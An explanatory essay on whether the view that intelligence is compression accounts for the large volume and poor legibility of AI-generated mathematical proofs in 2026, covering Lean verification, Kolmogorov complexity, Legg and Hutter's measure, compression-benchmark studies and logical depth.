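# Does the theory that intelligence is compression explain why AI produces more than humans but is harder to understand?

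## What is the puzzle about AI output and human understanding?

In AI-generated mathematics, an artificial intelligence (AI) system finds the argument for a theorem and usually writes it up. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. In July 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In February 2026, models solved more than half of ten research-level questions that mathematicians had set as a test. By the autumn, AI systems were solving hundreds of long-open problems, and many mathematicians were unhappy about it. Some worried about jobs or credit. Others complained that the proofs were hard to read and gave them little idea of why the theorems were true.

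### How much AI systems proved in 2026

On August 1 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had produced new results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. All ten had been open for at least a decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), and the release included a 249-page collection of manuscripts and a computer-checkable version of every proof. One result gives an upper limit on how densely spheres can fill a high-dimensional space. Another gives the largest volume that a convex shape can have when its center of mass is the only grid point inside it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten arguments at roughly $2,000 at the company's own prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help.

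The release of October 6 was far larger. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 722 papers on 372 open problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given it. OpenAI presented 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Within days, it had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard such corrections as normal at the frontier of mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimated that the average result took only about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent.

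Some of these results are very hard. A 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Earlier work had excluded only a narrowing sliver of the strip where the zeros can lie. A 62-page paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new papers from the same release, so a reader has to get through three machine-written papers to understand it from the ground up. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself followed in November. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) described it as 17 million lines of computer code with no paper.

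### The complaint

*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes reactions to the October release as ranging from excitement to frustration. The frustration has several sources. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede point out that for most of history nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Mathematicians could understand proofs and pass them on to each other. De Toffoli and Duede hold that the AI proofs don't offer this, and they would define a proof as something that mathematicians must be able to understand and share.

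That is partly a proposal about how to use the word "proof". The mathematician Terence Tao has a more specific complaint, which doesn't depend on how the word is defined. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he grants that the spelling, grammar and formatting of AI write-ups are nearly flawless, but says the writing very often spends pages on trivial steps and hurries past the most novel part of the argument, or even obscures it. It often fails to relate the result to earlier work, or to give an overview that would let a reader decide whether to go on. Tao also describes a backlog on websites that collect open problems. They already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them likely correct, and for a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to check them. In several cases the submitters said they were not qualified to judge the proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical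 proving* (2026) takes up another form of the complaint, that the proofs are "not written for humans".

All this is testimony from experts about the proofs they happened to read, and at least one group of experts has learned from an AI proof that they could follow. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, worked with two colleagues on a problem in geometry and got a proof of a simpler case from a system built on Google's Gemini. Vakil told Quanta Magazine that the proof was elegant and "beautifully written", and that the group could follow it line by line and saw in it a structure they had not seen before. They then used that structure to work out the general case. OpenAI has conceded that there is room for improvement, promising better exposition in future releases and funding for workshops on understanding major AI results.

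### What a computer checks

Many AI proofs come in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. A very small theorem is enough to show how this works. If a is at most b, and b is at most c, then a is at most c + 1. Here is a Lean proof, adapted from an example that Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, uses:

```lean
theorem small_step {a b c : Nat} (hab : a ≤ b) (hbc : b ≤ c) :
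    a ≤ c + 1 := by
  have hac : a ≤ c := Nat.le_trans hab hbc
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hac
```

The first two lines state the theorem. They introduce three natural numbers, name the two assumptions `hab` and `hbc`, and put the conclusion after the colon. The line that starts with `have` proves an intermediate claim, that a is at most c, from the assumptions that a is at most b and b is at most c. The last line uses the fact that any number at most c is also at most c + 1.

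The commands after `by` are tactics, instructions for building a proof. Lean follows them and produces a proof term, the complete formal object that stands behind the text. If one leaves out the details that Lean fills in by itself, the proof term here amounts to this:

```lean
fun hab hbc => Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans hab hbc)
```

This is a function that takes a proof that a ≤ b and a proof that b ≤ c, and returns a proof that a ≤ c + 1. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks that the function returns a proof of the theorem's stated conclusion. The kernel checks only the proof term, not the tactics. If someone had typed a + 1 ≤ c as the conclusion, no proof term would pass, because the claim is false when all three numbers are equal.

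The text and the proof term can differ a great deal in size. An author could replace the last two lines of the proof with `omega`, a tactic that settles simple arithmetic by a general procedure. The text would then be shorter but the proof term longer, because the procedure produces a more roundabout argument. Calling a proof "long" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whether we mean the text or the proof term.

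`Nat.le_trans` is a lemma, an intermediate result stated and proved so that larger proofs can use it. Anyone who writes Lean can use it by name, but the claim `hac` exists only inside this one proof. Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, stress this difference: a fact that an author proves inside a long proof is unavailable to everyone else, even if a hundred other theorems need it. Logicians use the word "cut" for proving an intermediate claim and then using it. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed that, in the standard systems of logic, any proof can be rewritten without cuts, though it may become much longer. So intermediate claims make proofs shorter and better organized, but they are never needed to establish that a theorem is true.

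The main shared collection of such lemmas is Mathlib, which hundreds of people have written over several years, with other contributors reviewing each proof before it is added. Asher and Pellegrino count about 2.36 million lines in it and 254,173 declarations, meaning theorems, definitions and similar items. Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, already has 6.5 million lines, written with little or no line-by-line human review. Aryal reports that OpenAI's public library contains 524 projects, and found about 36,000 theorems in a random sample of 96. If that sample is typical, the whole library holds nearly 200,000 theorems, though most are presumably intermediate steps toward other results.

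When a proof "checks in Lean", the statement in the code follows from Lean's rules, but that statement may not be the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, advises readers to run some tests before they rely on AI-generated code. According to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon, around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that never states the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. The check also doesn't establish whether a theorem is worth knowing. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, as the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks in Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*.

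### Legibility

Legibility is how easily a competent human reader can follow and check each step of a piece of work, see why the result holds, and reuse its parts. These three often go together, but a proof can allow one without the others.

Following a proof means confirming that each line comes from earlier lines. The small proof above is easy to follow. Each line of a proof several million lines long might be just as easy to confirm, but no person could follow the proof to the end.

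Someone who pictures a, b and c in order on a number line sees why the theorem is true, because a cannot lie beyond c, let alone beyond c + 1. They also notice that the "+ 1" is unnecessary, so the theorem could be stronger. The one-word `omega` version proves the same theorem but shows none of this. Tao thinks polish can even hinder understanding, because a text that presents routine and hard steps as equally simple can be "easy to read and hard to learn from". Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show the reader where to slow down. Physicists may face the same problem. The physics paper *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) warns that a formal check gives very strong assurance that a result is true but no physical understanding of why.

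Reuse doesn't require insight into a proof. Mathlib builds the real numbers out of infinite sequences of fractions, but outside a few files its authors rely only on the basic properties of the real numbers and could ignore the construction. To use a finished theorem, people only need to read its statement, but they can reuse parts of its proof only if the proof's author named the intermediate facts and stated them generally enough to apply elsewhere. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, mentions a report co-written by the mathematician Maryna Viazovska that similarly distinguishes code that the kernel accepts from code that people can read, maintain and reuse.

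When a mathematician calls a proof unreadable, it matters whether they can't follow it, can't reuse it, or can't see why the theorem is true. Splitting the proof into lemmas might make it easier to reuse, and a longer explanation might make it easier to follow, but neither guarantees that anyone will see why the theorem is true.

### Producing more and understanding more

The claim that AI systems produce more is about the number and difficulty of their results, and the results from 2026 leave little doubt that it is true. Whether anyone understands more is a separate question, which could be about the system or its readers. Counting theorems cannot show whether a model understands what it has proved. We can judge readers' understanding at least partly by whether mathematicians can explain the argument, teach it, and use its ideas on another problem.

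Counting theorems used to be a reasonable way to measure understanding, because someone had to understand a proof to find it. Tao divides the path from an open problem to settled knowledge into stages. Someone generates a proof, and someone verifies it. The author then communicates it, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and eventually the result enters the standard theory of its field, where what Tao calls the right proof replaces the first one. AI has greatly sped up generation and verification, but the later stages depend on experts' attention, which has not grown to match. Tao therefore expects proofs to pile up before each of these later stages, a problem he calls "proof indigestion".

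The backlog of AI proofs that people don't yet understand may be temporary. The essay *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (September 2026) reports the mathematician Scott Armstrong's view that people will still come to understand such proofs, but that understanding will come after the proof instead of before it. Armstrong expected this to happen within weeks in the case he had in mind. The essay also quotes Levent Doğan, who asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them.

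The answer to Doğan depends on what we take intelligence to be. One view, the compression account, is that intelligence consists in finding short descriptions of data. This seems to conflict with proofs that run to millions of lines. Does the compression account explain why AI systems produce more mathematics than people can read, and why people find it hard to understand? And is writing that people can understand a separate ability, or do systems gain it as they grow more capable?

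## Why do some researchers say that intelligence is compression?

The claim that intelligence is compression has a strong and a weak version, and people who use the slogan often don't say which one they mean. In the strong version, intelligence is defined as compression, so a system that describes the same data in fewer bits is by definition more intelligent. In the weak version, learning to describe data briefly is one way for a system to become capable, and there may be others. *The Slogan Strikes Again*, a 2026 forum post, takes the weak view and warns readers that they "aren't supposed to take this too literally". Both versions start from the undisputed mathematical result that predicting data and compressing it are, in a precise sense, the same task.

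### Why a better predictor gives a shorter code

A text can be sent as a string of zeros and ones. Each bit halves the remaining possibilities, so it takes three bits to pick out one of eight equally likely symbols. If some symbols are more common than others, the sender can use fewer bits on average by giving the common ones shorter codewords, but the supply of short codewords is limited. If 0 stands for the letter a, no other codeword may begin with 0, because the receiver couldn't tell where one codeword stops and the next starts. That choice uses up half of the available codewords. In general, a codeword of length l uses up a share 2^(−l), and the shares can't add up to more than 1. The average length is smallest when each symbol's share equals its probability p, which means its codeword is −log₂ p bits long. A symbol with probability 1/2 gets one bit, and a symbol with probability 1/1024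 gets ten.

Suppose the text is abab and the alphabet has four letters, a, b, c and d. A uniform predictor gives every letter a probability of 1/4 at every step. A pattern-finding predictor starts the same way, but after the first two letters it gives a higher probability to whichever letter would continue the alternation.

| Letter | Uniform predictor | Cost in bits | Pattern-finding predictor | Cost in bits |
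|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| b | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| a | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| b | 1/4 | 2 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Total | | 8 | | 5.19 |

Each total is a code length, the number of bits needed to send the text to a receiver who has the same predictor. The pattern-finding predictor has the lower total only because the pattern continued. If the last letter had been c, which it gave a probability of 1/24, that letter alone would have taken 4.6 bits and the total would have been 9.6, more than the uniform predictor's 8.

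Nobody can send 0.19 of a bit, so arithmetic coding encodes the whole text as a single number. As Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, the sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and keeps the part that belongs to the first letter, which is as wide as that letter's probability. The sender then divides this part in the same way for each later letter. For abab, the pattern-finding predictor leaves an interval of width 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 7/8, or about 0.027, and any number inside it identifies the text. Writing down such a number adds less than two bits to the 5.19, and the overhead stays below two bits for a text of any length. The receiver runs the same predictor and divides the interval in the same way to recover the letters.

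We can also turn any compressor into a predictor by treating a continuation as likely if adding it to the text makes the compressed file only slightly longer. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, an ordinary file compressor, this way to generate text, images and sound, though the images were much noisier than a language model's.

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model receives huge amounts of text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce the loss. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example above, the loss is 2 bits per letter for the uniform predictor and 1.3 for the pattern-finding one. So the loss is the code length divided by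 the length of the text (software often uses a different base for the logarithm, which only changes the unit). Pretraining therefore searches for weights that give the training text a short code.

However, the receiver also needs the model to decompress the text. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) used Qwen3, a family of language models with public weights, to compress news articles that appeared a year after the models' release. The 14-billion-weight model compressed the articles to 0.60 bits per byte, compared with 3.03 for gzip. But when Greene added the size of the weights to the message, the figure rose to about 112,000 bits per byte. Greene estimates that even the smallest model, with 600 million weights, would have to compress nearly 3 gigabytes of text before it beat a good conventional compressor.

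The sender and receiver can avoid transmitting the weights by starting with the same untrained model and training their copies identically on the data as it is sent. The total code length is then the sum of the losses during training, plus the length of the short program that does the training. A model that learns quickly therefore has a shorter total code than one that learns slowly, even if the slower one eventually predicts just as well.

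### From shortest programs to a definition of intelligence

All these code lengths depend on a particular predictor. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently studied what happens if a description may exploit any pattern that a computer can generate. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it, however long the program takes to run. In symbols,

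$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, \text{length}(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

where U is some fixed general-purpose computer. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. Most strings have no such program. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter than that, so fewer than one string in a thousand can shrink by more than ten bits.

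The choice of computer has a limited effect on K. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other with the help of a fixed program, so switching computers changes K by at most the length of that program, whatever the string. However, no procedure can compute K for all strings, so someone may find a short program for a string and never know whether a shorter one exists.

Solomonoff developed a method of prediction that favors short programs. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the idea with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone continues it with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next number is 58. We prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. Solomonoff's predictor makes this preference exact. It combines the forecasts of all possible prediction programs and gives a program of l bits a starting weight of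 2^(−l), so each extra bit halves the weight.

If a 1,000-bit program predicts a stream of data extremely well, Solomonoff's mixture can encode the stream using at most 1,000 bits more than that program's predictions would require, even if the stream is trillions of bits long. Over a long stream, the mixture therefore predicts almost as well as if people had known the right program in advance and used it. This is a theorem, but the mixture is uncomputable, so people can only approximate it.

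Minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is a version of this idea that statisticians can use. They choose the explanation that minimizes the length of the model plus the length of the data when encoded using the model. A curve that passes through every point on a graph takes many bits to specify but leaves no errors to record, while a straight line takes few bits to specify but leaves errors to record. Choosing the one with the smaller total helps statisticians avoid treating noise as a pattern.

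These methods only predict. Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea to an agent called AIXI, which also acts. AIXI gives a weight of 2^(−K) to every computable environment that fits its experience so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. AIXI is uncomputable, but according to Legg and Hutter, it provably converges to optimal performance in every environment where a general agent could do so.

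Legg and Hutter then derived a definition of intelligence from this agent. They had collected many informal definitions and condensed them to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Simple environments count for more. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment and badly in nearly all the others. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that it isn't straightforward to build a practical test from this formula, since one can compute its value only in the limit.

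Legg and Hutter are among the most cited sources for the compression account, but their formula scores an agent by the reward it earns across environments, not by how well it compresses. Description length only sets how much each environment counts. Compression helps indirectly, because an agent that finds the short description of its environment will usually predict it better and so choose better actions. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to simplicity. Legg and Hutter themselves admit that using a different reference computer can change which of two agents scores higher.

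The Hutter Prize, which Hutter founded in 2006, comes closer to the strong version. Its *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page invites people to compress a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia to less than the record of about 110 megabytes, on the grounds that file size is easier to define than intelligence. Its *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* page goes further and says that compression ratios "can be regarded as intelligence measures". An entry that beats the record by 3% earns 3% of the nominal half million euros. The decompression program counts toward the total size, so a contestant gains nothing by storing the text in a huge model.

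The choice of text rests on Matt Mahoney's argument in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006) that ideal text compression would amount to passing the Turing test. In that test, a machine has to converse so well that judges take it for a person. A program that gives the right probability to every possible reply in a conversation can also produce replies as a person would. The argument has held up fairly well, since today's chatbots began as models trained to minimize the code length of text, as a compressor does.

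Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the same mathematics to curiosity, and Chaitin applied it to understanding. According to Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress, which *Atomic Units of X* (2026) lists among the main information-theoretic accounts of intelligence, a curious system should seek data that it is learning to compress better. Random noise and patterns the system already knows are boring because neither allows such progress. Chaitin's slogan is "comprehension is compression". For Chaitin, a scientific theory is a program that computes the observations, and it explains them only if it is shorter than the observations. Philosophers dispute whether compression is enough for understanding, and *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defends a close tie between the two.

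Legg and Hutter also say Chaitin was perhaps the first to suggest, in 1982, that complexity theory could yield a formal intelligence test. José Hernández-Orallo later built one, the C-Test, from letter sequences whose difficulty is measured by a computable variant of Kolmogorov complexity. An easy item asks for the next letter after a, d, g, j, which is m. A harder one asks for the next letter after a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which is g because the sequence interleaves two simpler ones.

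The equivalence of prediction and compression, the near-independence of K from the choice of computer, and the guarantee for Solomonoff's predictor are all theorems, but none of them refers to intelligence. Minimum description length is an optional rule for choosing between explanations. Legg and Hutter's definition, the premise of the Hutter Prize, and the theories of Schmidhuber and Chaitin are proposals about what intelligence, curiosity or understanding is. We can ask whether such a proposal is useful and fits the cases we already agree on, but no further theorem about code lengths would prove it.

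### What happened when researchers measured language models

Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress different kinds of data. They collected a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, grayscale image patches and recorded speech, cut everything into 2,048-byte pieces, and used language models as the predictors for arithmetic coding. The largest model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained mainly on text. It reduced the text to 8.3% of its original size, the images to 48.0% and the speech to 21.0%. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for images and speech, 43.4% and 16.4%.) The image format PNG reduced the images to 58.5%, and the audio format FLAC reduced the speech to 30.3%.

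This is surprising, because Chinchilla had probably seen few if any images or recordings in training. It must have picked up the statistics of each piece while processing it. Small models the team trained only on Wikipedia couldn't do this. They compressed text well but made the image files about twice as large. All these figures leave out the models' weights. With them included, Chinchilla's output was about 140 times the size of the original data, so the experiment is evidence about prediction but not a practical way to store files.

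In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether better compressors are also better at other things, which the previous experiment didn't do. They measured how many bits per character 31 public language models from a range of organizations needed to encode web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. They chose recent material so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. Then they compared these figures with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning. The correlation was −0.93 overall and around −0.95 within each area (it is negative because models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher). A straight line predicted a model's average score to within about three percentage points.

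That is a tight fit for models with such different designs and training data, but the study has limits. It covered only base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. The relation was much weaker when the text didn't match the skill, for example when the team compared compression of ordinary web pages with mathematics scores. The team also left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit, because their training data apparently included some of the test questions and they scored higher than expected from their compression.

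In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding part of the study with more advanced models and at first found no clear relation between compression and benchmark scores. They suspected the benchmarks, because some models scored lower for badly formatted answers and others had been trained on similar questions. So they gave every model the same brief extra training in answer formats, added more programming languages and kinds of task, and measured compression on code from newly created repositories. They then found a strong relation between bits per character and the logarithm of the score, with a correlation of −0.956. The typical error was 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for a straight line. On the logarithmic curve, the same saving in bits raises the score more for a model that already compresses well.

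Compression and benchmark scores are associated, at least for base models, though the form of the association isn't settled and it takes some care to find. The association fits the weak version of the theory well. Whether it supports the strong version depends on how well the theory's proponents can answer some serious objections.

### Skill, learning and preparation for the future

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thinks that researchers who rely on measurements like these are measuring the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what a system knew at the start and how much practice it had. With unlimited data, developers can train even a system that learns very poorly to almost any level of skill. Neither a benchmark score nor a trained model's code length shows how much data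 was used in training.

Chollet also argues that the shortest description of past experience can be bad preparation for the future. Suppose a system has to label points on a line as true or false, and has seen that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if the number is above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and its correct label is true, that rule gets it wrong. A system that stored both earlier points and copied the label of the nearest one would get it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. Storing the points takes more space, which would have seemed wasteful before the new point arrived. Similarly, Chollet says, a ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest behavior that maximized candy so far would not be well educated.

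Defenders of the compression account can reasonably reply that the example is an objection to keeping the shortest rule and discarding the others, which Solomonoff's method doesn't do. His predictor keeps every program that fits the data, including the nearest-neighbor program, and shifts weight between them as new points arrive. The example also depends on the new point's label. If −0.1 had been false, the short rule would have been right and the nearest-neighbor rule wrong. Preferring simple rules works across many cases rather than in every one, so a single case can't refute it.

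The complaint about unlimited data is harder to answer, but the code length from training sender and receiver in step, described above, partly answers it. That code length adds up the losses from the first piece of data onward, so a system that needs less experience to find a pattern gets a shorter code. It measures learning speed in bits, which is much closer to what Chollet wants than the code length of a finished model. Chollet's own formula also uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure prior knowledge, experience and the difficulty of generalizing, so the two sides share most of their mathematics. They disagree about whether to score the description a system ends up with or how efficiently the system gets there, and the studies of language models measured only the description.

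Compression has also had some success on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to test this kind of efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) uses a neural network to approximate the best possible compression. Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, looks for short programs that reproduce the example grids. It solved a modest 13.33% of a public set of the second, harder version of ARC, but it used no neural network, no training on large amounts of data, and about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

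### Acting and searching

Case and Danger don't think that compression is the whole of intelligence, as the title of their paper suggests. In their program, compression determines which candidate rule is best, but an evolutionary search has to generate the candidates. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page and in principle determine the best move in every position, but knowing them doesn't make anyone a good player. Legg and Hutter object on similar grounds to tests in which a system only answers questions and never acts on its surroundings, writing that to succeed in the real world, you have to be "more than an insightful spectator".

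In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) try to extend the account to acting and searching by measuring the code length of an entire system, meaning a language model together with its tools and any searching it does. In one experiment, a model predicting the moves in 100 recorded chess games needed 9.8 bits per move on its own and 6.5 with a tool that listed the legal moves. In another, a sender had to transmit a short summary from which the receiver's model could regenerate a story with the same content. The average message took 292 bits when the sender tried one summary, and 128 when it tried 64 and, of those that worked, sent the one that took the fewest bits. More searching shortened the code, but with diminishing returns.

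They also point out that measuring in bits can show progress that doesn't appear in success rates. A system that succeeds once in 2^100 attempts and one that succeeds once in 2^10 would both look like failures in an ordinary test, but their code lengths differ by 90 bits.

This shows that the benefits of tools and search can be expressed in bits, but not that searching is a kind of describing. In the story experiment, the code got shorter because the sender did up to 64 times as much work, which the code length doesn't include. The chess experiment measured how well the system predicted people's moves, so finding much better moves would not have improved its score. Qin and Zhang conclude that code length means little unless the computing budget is also reported. That seems right, and it is a real concession for the strong version, because it adds a second quantity to the measure of intelligence.

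Newton's concept of force and Einstein's curved spacetime were new ways of describing the world. *AGI as Second Being* (2025) argues that compression presupposes such concepts and can't explain where they come from. A defender can answer that a new concept is worth adopting when it makes the total description shorter, as one law of gravity did for planets, tides and falling objects. This explains why the concept was worth having once Newton had it, but not how to find one. No procedure always finds the shortest description, so finding new concepts must take something besides a standard for judging them.

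### A correlation is not an identity

Even a perfect correlation between code length and benchmark scores wouldn't make them the same thing. Models with more weights and training data tend to predict text better and score higher on tests, so size and data could explain the correlation. There are also cases where compression and ability don't match, which couldn't happen if they were identical.

One exception to the link between compression and intelligence appears after pretraining, when developers put their models through post-training. This often includes reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's attempts and strengthen the behavior behind high scores. Post-training makes the model far more useful, but *Information Capacity* (2025) compared models before and after it and found that they got worse at compressing general text, with the largest losses in the newest models. Ranking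 the two versions of a model by how well they compress text would therefore put the less useful one first. *Compression Hacking* (2025) found a similar gap with a different metric, based on the models' internal representations instead of the text. The metric's correlation with model size was 0.935, but its correlation with capability across model families was only 0.445.

People are also a difficult case for the theory, because a fairly small language model seems to predict text better than they do. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that English carries about one bit of information per character, and Legg and Hutter report that people who guess the next letter do about that well. The Qwen3 model in Greene's test needed 0.60 bits per byte on news it had never seen. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but few would call the model more intelligent than the people it beats. A commenter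 on *The Slogan Strikes Again* raises the same problem and suggests that the human compressor is "much more universally applicable". People also have to predict objects, other people and the results of their own actions, so text is a small part of what they predict.

That reply may be correct, but it changes the claim. Defenders of the strong version now have to specify which data count and how much computation a system may use. If they choose the data to make the ranking match our existing judgments of who is intelligent, the definition adds little to those judgments. Otherwise, they have to accept results like the Qwen3 one. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by averaging over all computable environments, but their measure uses reward rather than compression, and nobody can compute it.

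The weak version requires much less, and there is a plausible mechanism behind it. Suppose a text contains many sums such as "17 plus 18 equals 35". A model that can't add has to spread its probability over dozens of possible answers, so it needs perhaps six bits to encode the answer to each sum. A model that can add needs almost none. Pretraining therefore strengthens whatever in the model performs addition, even though addition isn't an explicit training goal. The same applies to grammar, facts and the steps of an argument, wherever knowing them makes the next word easier to predict. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) credits Ilya Sutskever with a general argument of this kind, that compression explains why models learn so much from text without labels or instructions. It would also explain why *Information Capacity* could still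 treat a base model's loss as a reliable guide to how well the model performs after post-training.

However, code length counts every bit equally, and most of the bits in ordinary text encode names, phrasing and other details that take no reasoning to produce. A model could save many of these bits without getting better at mathematics, and a large improvement in reasoning might barely reduce its average code length. This is probably why Huang and colleagues had to measure compression on text that matched the skill they were testing.

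This evidence supports the weak version well, but the strong version is at best a decision about how to use the word "intelligence". For both versions, the measurements are of how well a system predicts existing text, most of it written by other authors. A system could predict that text very well and still write very long proofs.

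## What does the theory predict about the form of a machine's arguments?

In its ideal form, the compression account predicts almost nothing about whether people can read a machine's proofs. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs, and running time is crucial for proofs. To predict whether a proof will be readable, we have to limit the running time and specify what the reader already knows.

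### Why a billion-line proof can have a short description

In *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver*, Lacerda (2014) describes a program called a theorem pump. Given a statement T, the program checks every possible proof in turn, shortest first. When it finds a valid proof of T, it prints the proof and stops. If T has no proof, it runs forever.

The program consists of T plus fixed instructions for listing and checking proofs. So if T has a proof, then

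$$K(\text{shortest proof of } T) \le \text{length}(T) + c$$

where c is the length of the instructions and is the same for every theorem. (Lacerda leaves out a small logarithmic term, the cost of marking where T ends.) Suppose T takes 8,000 bits to write down, about a thousand characters, and the instructions take a million bits. If the shortest proof has a billion lines, it fills tens of gigabytes, but its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 126 kilobytes.

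This bound covers only the first proof in the list. To print a later one, the program also needs that proof's position in the list, and for a rambling proof this number can take nearly as many bits as the proof. But any proof that an AI system wrote has another short description. Anyone with the system's weights and software could print the proof again by rerunning the system with the same prompt and random seed, as long as the computation is exactly repeatable. Given the system, the proof's complexity is therefore little more than the length of the prompt and seed, whether the proof is short and elegant or a million lines of case-checking.

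We also can't tell from a statement how long its proof must be. If a program could compute a limit on the length of every statement's shortest proof, we could decide whether any statement is provable by checking all texts up to that limit. No procedure can decide this for every statement. Pudlak (1998) draws this conclusion for first-order logic in the survey *The Lengths of Proofs*. Lacerda gives a limit, but it uses the Busy Beaver function, which grows too fast for any program to compute.

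The same problem arises in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026). The paper proposes measuring a theorem's importance by dividing the length of its shortest proof by the length of its statement, so that theorems that are easy to state but laborious to prove score highly. It also mentions a version that uses Kolmogorov complexity for both lengths. By Lacerda's argument, the simplest proof is at most c bits more complex than the statement, and it can't be much simpler, because the proof contains the statement. So once the statement is complex enough for c to be negligible, the ratio in this version is always about 1 and can't measure the theorem's importance.

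### The time it takes to unpack a description

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that takes running time into account. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he defines an object's logical depth as, roughly, the number of steps a computer needs to produce it from a short description. The exact definition uses programs chosen by tossing a coin for each bit, which makes short programs more likely. An object is t deep with b bits of confidence if, among the programs that print it, those that finish within t steps make up less than 2^(−b) of the total probability. With b = 20, a random program that prints the object has less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing so within t steps.

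Depth differs from both randomness and simplicity. A random string is shallow, because no program for it is much shorter than one that copies it out, and copying is fast. A long row of zeros is also shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. Bennett's candidate for a deep string is the second million digits of pi. They look random, but short programs can calculate them, and all the known ones are slow. Nobody has proved that these digits are deep, because nobody has ruled out a short program that is fast.

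The billion-line proof is a candidate for the same reason. The theorem pump is a short description of it but takes extremely long to run. With 100 symbols to choose from, there are already 10^2000 texts of 1,000 symbols to check. An author who has found such a proof can give readers a short description and leave them most of the computation, or give them the full proof, which is very long. The two are equally good as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, but neither is useful to a mathematician who has only an afternoon to spend on it.

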